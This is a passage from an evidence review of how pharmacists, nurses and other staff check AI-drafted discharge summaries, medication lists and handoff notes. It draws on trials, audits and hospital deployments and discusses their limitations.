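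The trial has several weaknesses. The assessor knew who had written each summary and may have searched the physicians' lists harder. Based on earlier audits, the researchers had expected about 30% of standard summaries to contain an error, but the assessor found twice that. The panel rated only the errors the assessor had found, so it couldn't correct for any the assessor missed in the pharmacists' lists. The trial randomised only four subunits, so one unusually careful or careless team could have shifted the result. It also took place in a single hospital with a strong pharmacy service. These weaknesses are unlikely to account for a fourfold difference by themselves, but the gain at another hospital could differ.

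Before the trial, pharmacists already worked in the unit seven days a week, with extended hours, and took part in every discharge during working hours. That service presumably continued in the two control subunits, where well over half the summaries still had an error. Austin Health's procedure suggests a possible reason, because pharmacists there corrected the prescription, while the summary was a separate document that the physician was responsible for.

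At the Alfred, pharmacists became responsible for the medication section itself. Joshua Pevnick, a physician who has run a larger trial of pharmacists at discharge, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that a reliable system needs someone who has the time and training for the task and is accountable for it.

### Writing a list and checking one

The Alfred pharmacists wrote their section from scratch rather than checking a draft, so a hospital can't use the 15% as the expected error rate after a pharmacist reviews an AI draft.

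A pharmacist who writes the list starts from the reconciled drugs and has to decide what to do with each one, while one who checks a draft is likely to start from what is on the page, where omissions are easy to miss. This difference could matter a good deal, because omitted drugs made up 61% of the errors in the physicians' lists at the Alfred.

Austin Health's pharmacists came closer to checking. From April 2015, on seven wards, they reviewed the list in each draft summary, corrected the electronic prescription, imported the list again if necessary and typed in any missing changes. They then added a statement that a pharmacist had verified the list. Summaries with a clinically significant discrepancy fell from 43% to 15%, and the extra work took a median of five minutes per patient. But these pharmacists could rewrite whatever they found wrong, so the result doesn't separate the effect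 of checking from the effect of writing.

It also comes from a comparison of two years with no control group. Elliott and colleagues treated the prescription that a pharmacist had reconciled as correct. If the pharmacist had approved a wrong dose, a summary with the same wrong dose would have passed the audit. The figures therefore measure how faithfully the summaries carried over the pharmacists' decisions, but not how good those decisions were.

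Recorded verification may not fully explain the fall in discrepancies. Only 47% of the 2015 summaries had a record of verification. If the other 53% had kept the old discrepancy rate, about 23% of all summaries would have had a significant discrepancy even if every verified one were perfect, yet the audit found 15%. Pharmacists may have checked some summaries without recording it, because Elliott and colleagues had told them not to issue a correction for low-risk problems once a physician had signed. The attention that came with a pilot may also have made physicians more careful, and with fewer than a hundred summaries in each audit, chance could explain part of the gap.

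The improvement lasted on the four aged-care wards that kept the service. The share of their summaries with a significant discrepancy was 44% before the pilot, 12% during it and 24% by 2017. The first two figures come from only about 40 patients each, so the apparent rise after 2015 may not be real.

The earlier calculation of how many errors get through assumed that a pharmacist finds 90% of medication errors. At the Alfred, summaries written by pharmacists had about 89% fewer errors per patient than those written by physicians, but this compares two groups of authors. At Austin Health, significant discrepancies per patient fell by 76%, although verification was recorded for less than half the summaries. Neither figure can confirm the assumed sensitivity of 90%, because nobody counted the errors in each draft before a pharmacist saw it and then counted how many the pharmacist found.

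On this evidence, it is safer to keep the model from writing the medication list in an AI draft. The pharmacist would write the list, the hospital's software would insert it into the summary, and the model would draft everything else. Pharmacists can do this on a large scale. At the London teaching hospital in *The incidence and severity of errors in pharmacist-written discharge medication orders*, they write 75–80% of the discharge medication orders, roughly 24,000 a month. Somebody would still have to compare the list with the model's account of the stay, which might mention a drug that the physicians had since stopped.

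If a hospital lets the model draft the list, the pharmacist could complete the first three steps of reconciliation before opening the draft. The pharmacist would then start from an independent list, as pharmacists do when they write the section themselves. This is an inference from how the two tasks differ, and no trial has compared the two ways of working.

Two Australian physicians have objected to handing over the section. Their commentary, which Elliott and colleagues cite, warns against separating medication reconciliation from the rest of the discharge plan, though they still want pharmacists in the medical team, supporting the physicians who write the summary. Physicians also have to keep looking at the list, and they may not do so once it arrives complete. In *Implementation of a pharmacist‑led discharge intervention to improve medication information handover*, Percival, Gillespie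 and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine doctors and three pharmacists in Queensland after pharmacists there had begun preparing the discharge reconciliation. One doctor was reassured that two people had checked it. Two of the pharmacists weren't sure the doctors were looking closely, and one of them worried that nobody would notice if he stopped a home drug by mistake.

### Later trials

A trial in Dublin found no reduction in medication errors, largely because few patients had their medications reconciled at discharge. In *The impact of collaborative pharmaceutical care on hospital discharge medication error prevalence*, Kirwan, Allen and colleagues (2025) moved eight groups of patients in random order from ordinary ward pharmacy to a service in which pharmacists joined a medical or surgical team and could amend prescriptions themselves. The new service was meant to include discharge reconciliation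 for everyone, but the hospital hired no extra pharmacists, and only 6 of the 251 patients in the service received it, compared with 2 of 213 under ordinary care.

Among patients who could be assessed, clinically significant discharge errors affected 37 of 235 in the new service and 49 of 197 under ordinary care. The difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. However, the adjustment accounted for whether a pharmacist had been involved at all, and the service was partly meant to increase that involvement. Adjusting for it may therefore have removed some of the service's benefit along with the confounding. In both groups, patients with some pharmacist input had fewer of these errors.

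In an earlier, uncontrolled study of the same service, the share of patients with significant errors fell from 15.8% to 0.9%. The Dublin pharmacists dealt with more patients and doctors in the later trial than in that pilot, so a hospital should be wary of planning around results from a small, well-staffed pilot.

It's less clear that better reconciliation keeps patients out of hospital. Pevnick, Kennelty and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmacist-Led Discharge Care to Reduce Postdischarge Health Care Utilization*, randomised 6,478 hospital stays at two American academic centres. The patients were at least 55 and took ten or more long-term drugs, or three or more high-risk ones such as blood thinners and insulin. Pharmacists reviewed the medications, taught the patient, reconciled the discharge list, contacted the family doctor and pharmacy, and phoned the patient afterwards. The work took a median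 of 67 minutes per stay and cost an estimated $101.

Within 30 days, 25.6% of these patients had an unplanned hospital or emergency visit, compared with 26.4% of those who received usual care. The confidence interval ran from a reduction of 3.5 percentage points to an increase of 1.7, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. The trial also enrolled about a third fewer stays than planned. Usual care was also good, since pharmacy staff tried to reconcile every patient's drugs on admission, and 30% of the usual-care patients also had them reconciled at discharge.

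Results were better in one subgroup, the 589 patients who scored low on a test of how well they understood and took their medicines. Of those who had the pharmacists' help, 18.3% had an unplanned return to the study hospitals, compared with 28.8% of those who had usual care. Pevnick and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance, but the scores were missing more often in the usual-care group. If the effect is real, it may come more from the teaching and phone calls than from a more accurate document.

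Other evidence on harm is similarly mixed. Pevnick and colleagues cite a 2023 systematic review of medication review in hospital by Cochrane, which pools the results of medical trials. The review covered 9,561 patients, found a 7% relative reduction in readmissions, and rated the evidence as moderately certain. *Clinical pharmacist intervention to improve medication safety for hip fracture patients*, a non-randomised trial, found better medication information in summaries but no change in readmissions or deaths. Readmission is an insensitive measure of a medication list's quality, since most patients who come back do so for other reasons. A family doctor may also notice that warfarin is still on the list and prevent the harm, in which case the error would never show up in these figures.

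### Lists written by a language model

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well pharmacists find errors in medication lists that a language model wrote for discharge summaries. Mehri and colleagues used only physicians as reviewers in the Groningen evaluation. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, seven critical-care pharmacists reviewed drug regimens written by models, but these were treatment plans for case descriptions, and there were no discharge prescriptions to compare them with.

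In another study, pharmacists often disagreed about what AI text had left out. Jones and colleagues, whose work is discussed in the 2026 commentary *Beyond GPT-4*, had GPT-4 rewrite 20 British guidelines on injectable medicines to make them easier to read. Three pharmacists then looked for changes in the content. At least one of them reported an omission in 30 of 153 subsections, but all three agreed on only eight. Of all the issues raised, 65% were reported by only one of the three. Some of those may have been false alarms, and without a reference standard nobody can tell how many. If most were real, a hospital that relied on one pharmacist would miss many of them.

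Omissions also seem to be the main problem when models reconcile medications themselves. In all 20 combinations of language model and data format tested in *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), models left out drugs more often than they listed incorrect ones. A pharmacist who checked only the listed drugs would therefore miss most of the errors.

Leaving out an instruction to stop a drug can be as dangerous as leaving out a drug. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* gives an example in which a physician had replaced atenolol, a heart and blood-pressure drug, with metoprolol. The model's discharge instructions mentioned the metoprolol but didn't tell the patient to stop atenolol. The two drugs have similar effects, so a patient who took both could end up with a dangerously slow pulse. Each drug would look reasonable by itself, but a pharmacist with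 the list of the patient's home medications would notice that atenolol had been neither continued nor stopped.

Models can also make mistakes about a patient's medications when their drug information is correct. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), a model reviewed the medications of 277 British patients. Its failures came mainly from poor reasoning about context, such as applying a standard guideline without adjusting it for the patient, and less often from gaps in drug knowledge. Pharmacists are trained to make those adjustments, but they need context that the record doesn't always contain.

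### Reasons missing from the record

Suppose Mrs Hale had also been taking ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, before she came in, and the order ended on her third day with no explanation. The pharmacist can see that it stopped, but not why. If it was stopped because her kidney function had worsened, her family doctor might restart it once she recovered. If ramipril had given her a cough, the doctor should probably choose a different drug. If somebody had forgotten to restart it, it belongs on the discharge prescription.

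The pharmacist could look at the patient's blood tests and make a good guess at why the physician stopped the ramipril. But if the summary states that guess as the reason, the statement is unsupported, even if an expert made the guess and it turns out to be right. Only that physician, or a colleague who took part in the decision, can confirm the reason.

One doctor whom Percival and colleagues interviewed admitted to not always knowing why a drug had been stopped or suspended. The project had asked doctors on the wards to record their reasons, but the pharmacists described reasons that were hard to find in the ward-round notes or too vague to use, such as "acutely unwell".

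Elliott and colleagues found that before pharmacists at Austin Health began reviewing the summaries, 53% of clinically significant medication changes appeared in them and 49% came with a reason. Afterwards, 81% appeared but only 67% came with a reason, even though the auditors counted a reason as given if a reader could easily work it out from the diagnosis. Pharmacists were better at getting changes into the summary than at getting them explained. Two years later, summaries on the aged-care wards still left about a third of significant changes unexplained.

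## What can nurses check?

Nurses can compare much of a handoff note with the record, as pharmacists do with a medication list. They can also correct the note from what they saw during the shift, which few other reviewers were there to see. Hospitals already rely on nurses to catch mistakes in AI-written handoff notes, but nobody appears to have measured how many they catch.

### From the record and from the bedside

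Vital signs, lines, wounds and pending tests should all be in the record. A line is a tube into a vein or artery, and its entry should give the site and date of insertion. The wound chart covers location, size and dressing changes, and the laboratory system lists samples awaiting results. If Mrs Hale's draft wrongly put her pressure sore on the right heel, a documentation specialist with the wound chart could spot the error as well as a nurse could. A nurse would probably be quicker, and more likely to question a value that matches the record but can't be right, such as an oxygen level of 59% in a patient who was chatting over lunch.

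Other things are hard to judge without having been there. The table imagines the evening before Mrs Hale goes home.

| | Entry in the record | What her nurse saw |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Walks 20 metres with a frame | She needed a hand on her back for the last five |
| Confusion | Knew the date and place at 10 am | After dark she called the nurse by her sister's name |
| Family readiness | Nurse showed her daughter how to change the dressing | The daughter turned away when she saw the sore |
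| Work this shift | Heel dressing due today | Nobody has changed it, because Mrs Hale was away at a scan |

Every entry in the middle column is true, so a draft built from them would pass a comparison with the record. But anyone who followed that draft would send home a woman who lives alone, gets confused at night and has nobody to dress her heel. A better model wouldn't help, because it wouldn't receive the missing information either. A physician reading the record from another floor would also lack it.

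The nurse can write these observations down so that the model and the physician can use them. But the software may gather the notes before the nurse makes an end-of-shift entry. Even observations charted on time can be left out of the model's input, as the flowsheets were in Groningen.

Work done during the shift is especially easy to misreport, because a plan and a completed task can sound alike. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* examined AI summaries of phone calls about heart attack patients. Several times, the referring physician said that a drug was under consideration or ready to give, and the model recorded it as given. The raters could catch these errors because they could compare the summary with the call. On a ward, the nurse who was about to give the drug may be the only person who knows it wasn't given.

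Some evidence suggests that people who have just seen the patient find things to dispute in a draft. In *Generative AI Summaries to Facilitate ED Handoff*, Genes, Simon and colleagues asked emergency clinicians to rate GPT-4 handoff summaries while still on shift. Across 50 cases, clinicians disagreed with the model's account of the patient's stability, vital signs or tests in eight responses and noted omissions in six. They raised safety concerns in 6% of cases. The clinicians weren't nurses, and the study didn't compare them with reviewers who had only the record, so it can't show how much their first-hand knowledge added.

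Some of what nurses know is hard to put into words. *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* (Conway, Hada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a nurse who mentions that a patient "seems off today". A colleague who knows the patient may hear real concern in this. Two experienced nurses went through 203 invented handovers and marked every phrase that expressed uncertainty, including vague wording, second-hand information and unclear responsibility. They agreed barely more than they would have by chance (kappa 0.12). They agreed much better (0.75) on whether a handover had covered the items on a checklist. GPT-5.2 also did poorly on uncertainty, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 1 would mean it found every phrase both nurses had marked and nothing else. A hospital therefore can't count on software, or even a second nurse reading a transcript,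 to recover a worry that the first nurse only hinted at.

A nurse's first-hand knowledge is also limited to the shifts they worked. In a hospital with three shifts a day, Mrs Hale's eight-day stay would cover about 24 shifts. The nurse who discharges her may have met her only that morning, and would then know no more about her first week than anyone else with the record. Nurses are therefore much better placed to check a handoff note, which mostly concerns the last few hours, than the nursing parts of a discharge summary. A hospital could ask a nurse who had looked after the patient for several days to check the summary, if one was on duty.

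A nurse's correction can create a problem for the next reviewer. Suppose the nurse adds that Mrs Hale gets confused after dark, and no chart mentions it. A reviewer who later compares the summary with the record would have to mark the sentence as unsupported, although it may be the most useful one there. The nurse is reporting what she saw, unlike the pharmacist in the earlier ramipril case, who would have been guessing at someone else's reason. Charting the observation with a time and a name would help later readers trace it.

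### Handoff formats as checklists

Nurses rarely start a handoff with a blank page. Many hospitals use a fixed format whose headings prompt them for each kind of information. The two best known are ISBAR and I-PASS:

| ISBAR | Mrs Hale's evening handoff | I-PASS | Mrs Hale's evening handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Name, age, bed | Illness severity | Stable, but watch her tonight |
| Situation | Heart failure, going home tomorrow | Patient summary | Heart failure, 6 kg of fluid lost, now on tablets |
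| Background | New atrial fibrillation, lives alone | Action list | Change the heel dressing, chase the thyroid test |
| Assessment | Steady by day, confused this evening | Situation awareness | If she is still confused in the morning, ring the doctor before she leaves |
| Recommendation | Change the dressing, recheck her before discharge | Synthesis by receiver | The night nurse repeats the main points and asks questions |

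Hospitals also use SBAR, which leaves out the first heading. All three formats work like the checklists described earlier, so both nurses can see if "Action list" is blank. Some headings also require judgement. A nurse can't fill in "Illness severity" by copying numbers, so the heading gives the nurse a chance to mention that something seems wrong.

The text under a heading can be incomplete, and the format doesn't determine how much detail a patient needs. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) divides the check into two steps, first judging whether an item is required for this patient and then whether the note covers it fully. A wound plan is required for Mrs Hale but not for a patient with intact skin. On invented SBAR notes, a small language model trained for the task found about 76% of the cases where safety information was missing.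 Models that first decided whether an item was required classified the notes more accurately overall.

Software does less well at judging whether a conversation really covered a topic. In Conway and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 scored 0.85 across the whole checklist, which included lines, pain, skin, mobility and fluid balance. It identified every handover in which both nurses agreed that skin care had come up. But only 55% of the handovers it marked as covering skin care had done so by the nurses' standard. That figure is very uncertain because few handovers covered the topic. Still, wrongly marking a topic as covered is worse than missing one, because a night nurse who sees a tick beside "skin" has no reason to ask about it.

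In the last step of I-PASS, the receiving nurse says back what she has understood, and the outgoing nurse listens for anything wrong or missing. If the night nurse repeats everything except the dressing, the day nurse knows that the task didn't get across. If the night nurse asks when the dressing was last changed, the day nurse may realise that nobody changed it. *Factors associated with nurses’ perceptions*, a study of handovers in Hong Kong, lists failure to ask clarifying questions as a risk to patients.

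Read-back confirms that two people share the same understanding, but that understanding may be wrong. If the day nurse reads out an AI draft that puts the sore on the wrong heel, the night nurse will repeat the wrong heel and both will think the handoff was correct. If they did the handoff at the bedside, they could lift the blanket and catch the mistake. A hospital that lets the night nurse read the draft on a screen instead of talking to the day nurse loses the read-back.

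### Trials of structured handoffs

The strongest evidence for structured handoffs comes from studies of physicians. *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a decade of studies of handoffs within hospital units. The best-known study introduced I-PASS among residents (doctors in training) at nine paediatric programmes and covered 5,516 admissions before the change and 5,224 after it.

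| Per 100 admissions | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 |

These are falls of 23% and 30%, but the study had no control group. Three of the nine sites had no statistically significant reduction in errors, and one had more errors afterwards. The residents also received a two-hour workshop, simulation practice and feedback from senior doctors who watched them, alongside a campaign to change attitudes to handoffs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the headings, the read-back or the extra attention.

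The two randomised trials of I-PASS in the review found no significant effect on patients' clinical outcomes. Many of those outcomes, such as length of stay, were poor measures of handoff quality. A German trial in seven intensive care wards tested a version of ISBAR that includes read-back. Its 61 participants were also physicians. Mortality, length of stay and readmissions didn't differ significantly between this version and a comparison checklist.

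McCarthy and colleagues rate the evidence for I-PASS as moderately certain and note that all the evidence on patient outcomes is about physicians. They rate the evidence on SBAR, which comes mainly from nurses, as low certainty. In an older review they discuss, four of the five studies of SBAR in handoffs reported safer care, but the quality of the research was poor. They consider it unsettled whether findings from one profession apply to the other.

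*Effects of the I-PASS Nursing Handoff Bundle on communication quality and workflow* tested I-PASS with nurses in a paediatric intensive care unit in 2011 and 2012. The share of handoffs with a to-do list rose from 35% to 100%, and the share in which the receiving nurse had an opportunity to ask questions rose from 34% to 73%. Handoffs took about as long, with a median of 19.9 minutes compared with 18.8 before. The study had no control group, and it measured what nurses talked about, so it doesn't show whether the children came to less harm. But in two thirds of the handoffs before I-PASS, the receiving nurse had no chance to ask anything, so a hospital shouldn't assume that read-back already happens on its wards.

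### AI drafts in three Taiwanese hospitals

The largest published account of nurses reviewing AI handoff notes comes from Taipei Medical University, which runs three hospitals. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first three months of use, from October to December 2024. The model was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now old.

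When a nurse selects a patient, the software gathers data from the hospital's separate record systems, including those for laboratory results, scans, operations and blood products. It sends each kind of data to the model with its own instructions and assembles the answers into a handoff document based on ISBAR. The nurse reviews the draft, edits it where needed and clicks "Confirm".

During development, the hospitals stopped using the model for vital signs because it sometimes produced an average body temperature that wasn't in the record, even though its instructions prohibited new values. They displayed the recorded values directly instead, which is the arrangement suggested earlier for medication lists.

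The document has less room for what nurses know first-hand. It has sections for test results, scans, wounds and consultations, but none for mobility or the family. Nurses used to write their recommendations in a blank field, but the model now drafts those too. One blank field remains, under "Others". Nurses can still add anything, but no heading prompts them to mention, for instance, that Mrs Hale was confused after dark.

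Nurses edited about 73% of roughly 327,000 drafts. The rate ranged from 51% on one hospital's day shift in October to 86% on another's overnight shift in December.

The edit rate can't show whether nurses were catching errors. A nurse might correct a wrong date, add something she had seen, or reword a clumsy sentence, and each would count as one edited draft. An unedited draft might have no errors, or it might contain one that the nurse missed. Measuring error detection requires knowing how many errors the drafts contained, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no reference standard for this and didn't classify the edits. In the paediatric emergency trial described earlier, clinicians edited most of the drafts but still missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations.

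The edit rates also changed in ways that are hard to explain by the quality of the drafts. At Wan Fang Hospital, the rate fell from 80% to 60% on the night shift between October and November, but rose from 51% to 62% on the day shift. At Shuang Ho Hospital, the reported numbers of drafts that nurses edited were identical in October and November (9,717 on day shifts, 11,886 on night shifts and 11,884 on overnight shifts), although the number of documents changed. One month's figures were probably copied into the other's column.

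The time savings look more solid. In September, before the change, nurses took an average of 3.5 to 4.3 minutes to complete each patient's document, depending on the hospital and shift. Afterwards, the averages ranged from 1.2 to 2.5 minutes. However, there is only one month of data from before the change, and the times for that month may include some pauses, because nurses often stopped to deal with patients and finished the document later.

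The time nurses spent reviewing is less clear. Chen and colleagues divide the total into the time the model took to write the draft and the time the nurse took to review, revise and confirm it. The model's share is about 13% for every hospital, shift and month, from the slowest (19.8 seconds of 2.54 minutes) to the fastest (9.2 seconds of 1.17 minutes). If the software had timed the two steps separately, the share should have varied, because a complicated patient might need much more checking but only slightly more writing. Statistical tests on the two steps and on the total also gave identical results, as they would if each step were a fixed fraction of the total. The review time may therefore be an estimate, although the total could still be right.

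Even the total of a minute or two is too short to compare a whole document with all those record systems. Nurses who had just spent a shift with the patient may have relied mainly on memory, which would work well for a dressing they had changed themselves but badly for a scan report they had never opened.

### HCA's Nurse Handoff

HCA Healthcare, an American company with about 190 hospitals, has built a similar tool called Nurse Handoff with Google. Almost everything known about it comes from the two companies. Google's *Can AI save nurses millions of hours of paperwork?* describes a screen with the patient's record on one side and the AI-generated report on the other. The software retrieves citations for the generated text, and nurses can add their own notes during the shift. Both features should make checking easier, because nurses can look for the source of a statement without opening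 another system and record observations while they still remember them.

Nurses also helped develop the tool. A group of early testers went through its output three or four times and marked anything unnecessary, repetitive, inaccurate or missing. A count of what they marked, compared with a separate review of the same reports, would show how well nurses find errors, but the companies have published only ratings. At one hospital, nurses rated the tool as 86% factual and 90% helpful, but Google doesn't explain whether the 86% is a share of statements, a share of reports or an average score.

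By March 2026, HCA Healthcare had tested its own product, Nurse Handoff, in eight hospitals and more than 40 medical and surgical units, according to its *Meet the Innovators* (2026). HCA's *Industry-Leading Innovation Produces Industry-Leading Outcomes* (2026) claims an 83% reduction in safety events related to shift handoffs. It cites a 2025 study that HCA hasn't published, but doesn't name the study or give the number of events, so the reduction could be from 60 events to 10 or from six to one. The count also depends on staff noticing and reporting the events.

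### Nurses as judges of AI summaries

Three clinical nurses compared AI-generated and physician-written summaries of children admitted for surgery. They rated 117 patient summaries on nine qualities, using a standard questionnaire with scores up to 5. The AI summaries scored higher on seven, including usefulness and ease of understanding. The physicians' summaries scored higher on accuracy (an average of 4.80 against 4.06) and on being up to date (4.56 against 4.06).

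This is weak evidence for a hospital planning a check. The three nurses often disagreed, and their agreement was fair on five of the qualities and slight on the other four. They also gave their impressions of accuracy rather than looking for specific errors that someone else had confirmed. Their scores do suggest that nurses can like a summary and still have doubts about its accuracy, so a hospital shouldn't use satisfaction ratings to measure accuracy.

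Conway and colleagues instead used the two nurses' shared answers as the reference standard for scoring the models. This treats the nurses' judgement as correct by definition, so it can't show how often they miss something.

Other evaluations of handoff tools didn't use nurses as reviewers. At Duke University Hospital, a tool drafts handoffs for attending physicians in a cardiothoracic intensive care unit. According to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute, two critical care physicians validated the tool's output and two medical students checked it. DIHI reported that 98.4% of the output passed manual checks for factual accuracy. It has since funded a tool for nurses' handoffs, which would be a good opportunity to test nurses as reviewers.

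The earlier calculation of how many errors get through assumed that a nurse finds 80% of nursing errors. No study supports that number or any other. Researchers could measure the rate fairly easily for content in the record by planting known errors in handoff drafts, such as a wrong wound site or a missing test, and counting how many the nurses found.

First-hand knowledge is harder to test because the record can't serve as the reference standard. Someone else would have to examine the patient at about the time of the handoff, without seeing the draft or the nurse's corrections. In Mrs Hale's case, a second nurse could walk with her, ask her where she was and look at her heel. The researchers could then compare those findings with the draft before and after her own nurse checked it.

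## Can less-expert reviewers do a specialist's checking without AI?

Hospitals gave parts of a specialist's checking to other staff long before language models could write clinical summaries. Nurses have screened records for signs of injury, pharmacy technicians have taken medication histories, and transcriptionists have corrected physicians' dictated notes. These reviewers mostly did well when they could compare two sources and knew what counted as a mismatch. They did worse when they had to interpret a fact, although specialists also disagreed with each other on some of those questions.

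### Nurses who screen for physicians

The best-known example is the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which measured how often medical care injures hospital patients. For *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) drew a random sample of records from 1984 from 51 hospitals in New York State. Trained nurses and medical-records analysts first screened each record for any of 18 criteria. A later Dutch project used a similar list, set out in *Design of a retrospective patient record study*. That list includes an unplanned return to the operating room, an unplanned transfer to intensive care and an infection acquired in hospital.

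If a record met a criterion, two physicians independently judged whether medical care had injured the patient (an "adverse event") and whether the care had been negligent. A supervising physician settled disagreements about adverse events.

The screeners flagged 7,817 of 30,195 records, or 26%. Physicians read nearly all of these and found 1,278 adverse events, about one for every six records they read. Most flags were therefore false alarms, but the screening still cut the physicians' reading by about three quarters.

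To measure what the screeners missed, a supervisor rescreened 1% of all the records on a blank form. Measured against the supervisor's answers, the first screening had a sensitivity of 89%, compared with 85% in a pilot study. The sample was only about 300 records, of which perhaps 80 met a criterion, so the true sensitivity could easily be several points higher or lower. The supervisor also used the same criteria as the screeners, so both would have missed any injury that met none of them. The 89% therefore measures how well the screeners applied the criteria, and the share of injuries they caught may have been lower.

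The physicians also had trouble judging negligence consistently. A second team reviewed 318 flagged records and agreed with the original physicians about adverse events in 89% of them (kappa 0.61). For negligence, agreement was 93%, but kappa was only 0.24. The percentage is high because both reviews found no negligence in most records. At least one review found negligence in 25 records, and both found it in only four. Brennan and colleagues point out that only two teams took part in this test, and that their pilot, with more physicians, had produced better agreement on negligence. Still, almost all of these reviewers were board-certified internists or surgeons, so difficulty judging negligence reliably would not have been unique to nurses.

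### The same kind of screening with worse results

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit, popularised a quicker method called the Global Trigger Tool. Two reviewers, usually nurses, separately search a record for 54 triggers, such as the use of restraints, that may point to harm. They spend no more than 20 minutes on each record and read only the parts that relate to a trigger. They then agree on their findings and take them to a physician, who makes the final decision but doesn't usually read the record.

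Estimates of the tool's sensitivity vary widely. California Healthline's *Hospital Errors 10 Times Higher Than Previously Estimated, Study Finds* describes a comparison in which the tool found 354 of 393 adverse events (90%). *Performance Characteristics of a Methodology to Quantify Adverse Events over Time* (Sharek, Parry and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of the tool in ten North Carolina hospitals, where the hospitals' own teams found 49% of the events that experienced reviewers found, and outside teams found 34%. Both groups raised few false alarms, with specificities of 94% and 93% respectively.

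The 90% figure is less useful because its total of 393 events included only those found by the tool, the hospitals' own reporting systems or a set of automated safety indicators. The other two methods found only 39 events that the tool had missed, and events that all three missed weren't counted. Sharek and colleagues used a much stricter reference standard. A hospital could make the same mistake with AI summaries if it scored its reviewers only against the errors that staff later happened to report.

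In *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues (2013) compared the Harvard method with the Global Trigger Tool on the same 350 orthopaedic admissions at a Swedish hospital. Each method had its own team of one nurse and two physicians. After both stages of review, the Harvard team had found 151 of the 160 known adverse events (94%), and the Global Trigger Tool team had found 99 (62%). Both percentages are probably too high, because the 160 include only events that at least one team found.

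The teams differed in experience as well as method. The nurse on the Harvard team knew orthopaedics and the hospital's electronic record, and one of the team's physicians was a senior orthopaedic surgeon. The second team was experienced with the Global Trigger Tool, but its members had trained in other specialties and mostly used other record systems. Unbeck and colleagues list a lack of orthopaedic knowledge as a possible reason for several of the 43 events the second team missed, including a mistreated fracture. It can't explain all of them, because eight were urinary retention, which any ward nurse would recognise. The nurse who knew the department was also faster, taking a median of three minutes per record compared with eight. Hospitals choosing people to check summaries should probably give knowledge of the ward and its records at least as much weight as grade.

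How much of the record the physician reads at the second stage also matters. In *Validation of triggers and development of a pediatric trigger tool*, physicians confirmed about half of the events that nurses had flagged and found another 24 that the nurses had missed. They found these because they independently reviewed the records they received instead of only ruling on the nurses' findings.

### Pharmacy technicians

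The strongest evidence for delegation comes from a randomised trial at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, reported in *Improving admission medication reconciliation with pharmacists or pharmacy technicians* (Pevnick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018). The trial enrolled 306 medically complex emergency patients whom physicians had decided to admit. Their electronic records already listed an average of 15 medications.

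A pharmacist took the medication history for one group before the physicians wrote their orders, and a pharmacy technician did the same for another. The third group had usual care, in which the history depended on old records and whatever the nurses and physicians had time to find out. The next day, an expert pharmacist took a fuller history from each patient as the reference standard.

| Average per patient | Usual care | Pharmacist | Technician |
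|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the medication history | 8.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Resulting errors in hospital orders | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Resulting order errors that were serious or life-threatening | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The technicians reduced errors by about as much as the pharmacists, who have years more training. The trial wasn't designed to prove that the two were equally good, but a rough calculation from the published averages and spread is consistent with technicians making between about 0.7 more and 0.5 fewer errors per patient than pharmacists. Either difference would be small compared with the 6.5-error difference between technicians and usual care.

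The technicians, however, presented every history to a supervising pharmacist, who decided whether any source needed rechecking and then entered the list in the record. The researchers counted errors only after this step, so the 1.5 figure reflects the work of a technician and a pharmacist together. The expert pharmacists also knew which group each patient was in, and they started from the first history, which could have led them to repeat some of its mistakes.

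Using technicians also saved no money once Pevnick and colleagues included the supervising pharmacist's time. Technicians took an average of 79 minutes per patient and pharmacists 59, though that difference could be due to chance. A hospital might still choose technicians if it can't recruit enough pharmacists, but it is unlikely to save money unless the pharmacist can safely do less checking.

Technicians can also do better than staff with more clinical training. The review *What is the evidence that a pharmacy team working in an acute or emergency medicine department improves outcomes for patients* describes a study of 204 emergency patients in the US state of Georgia. Medication histories were accurate for 94% of the patients seen by technicians and 58% of those seen by nurses, with 7 and 131 discrepancies respectively. It was a small, retrospective study at one hospital, and the nurses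 may have been seeing sicker patients or working in busier parts of the department. But taking medication histories is a large part of a technician's job, while an emergency nurse does it between many other tasks. Who counts as "less expert" therefore depends on the task, and a nurse may be the less-expert reviewer of a medication list.

Some hospitals use "tech-check-tech", in which one pharmacy technician fills a prescription and another checks it, which a pharmacist would normally do. *Documenting the evolution of the relationship between the pharmacy support workforce* cites a review of several studies that found technicians about as accurate as pharmacists at this. The second technician checks that the drug, strength and quantity match the prescription. The pharmacist still judges whether the patient should take the drug.

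Accuracy can be a misleading measure of this kind of work. If one filled prescription in 200 contains a mistake, a checker who approved everything without looking would be right 99.5% of the time. Approving every appointment date in AI summaries would also produce high accuracy if the model rarely got them wrong. The technician's sensitivity, the share of mistakes they catch, is more informative, though a hospital may have to plant mistakes to measure it.

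### Transcriptionists and dictated notes

Dictated notes are the closest precedent for AI drafts, because software writes the text, someone who isn't a physician corrects it, and the physician then signs. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) followed 217 notes by 144 physicians through these stages. For the reference standard, a pharmacy or medical student replayed each recording at different speeds and transcribed it word for word. Two practising physicians then decided which errors could affect the patient's care or have other consequences, such as a billing mistake.

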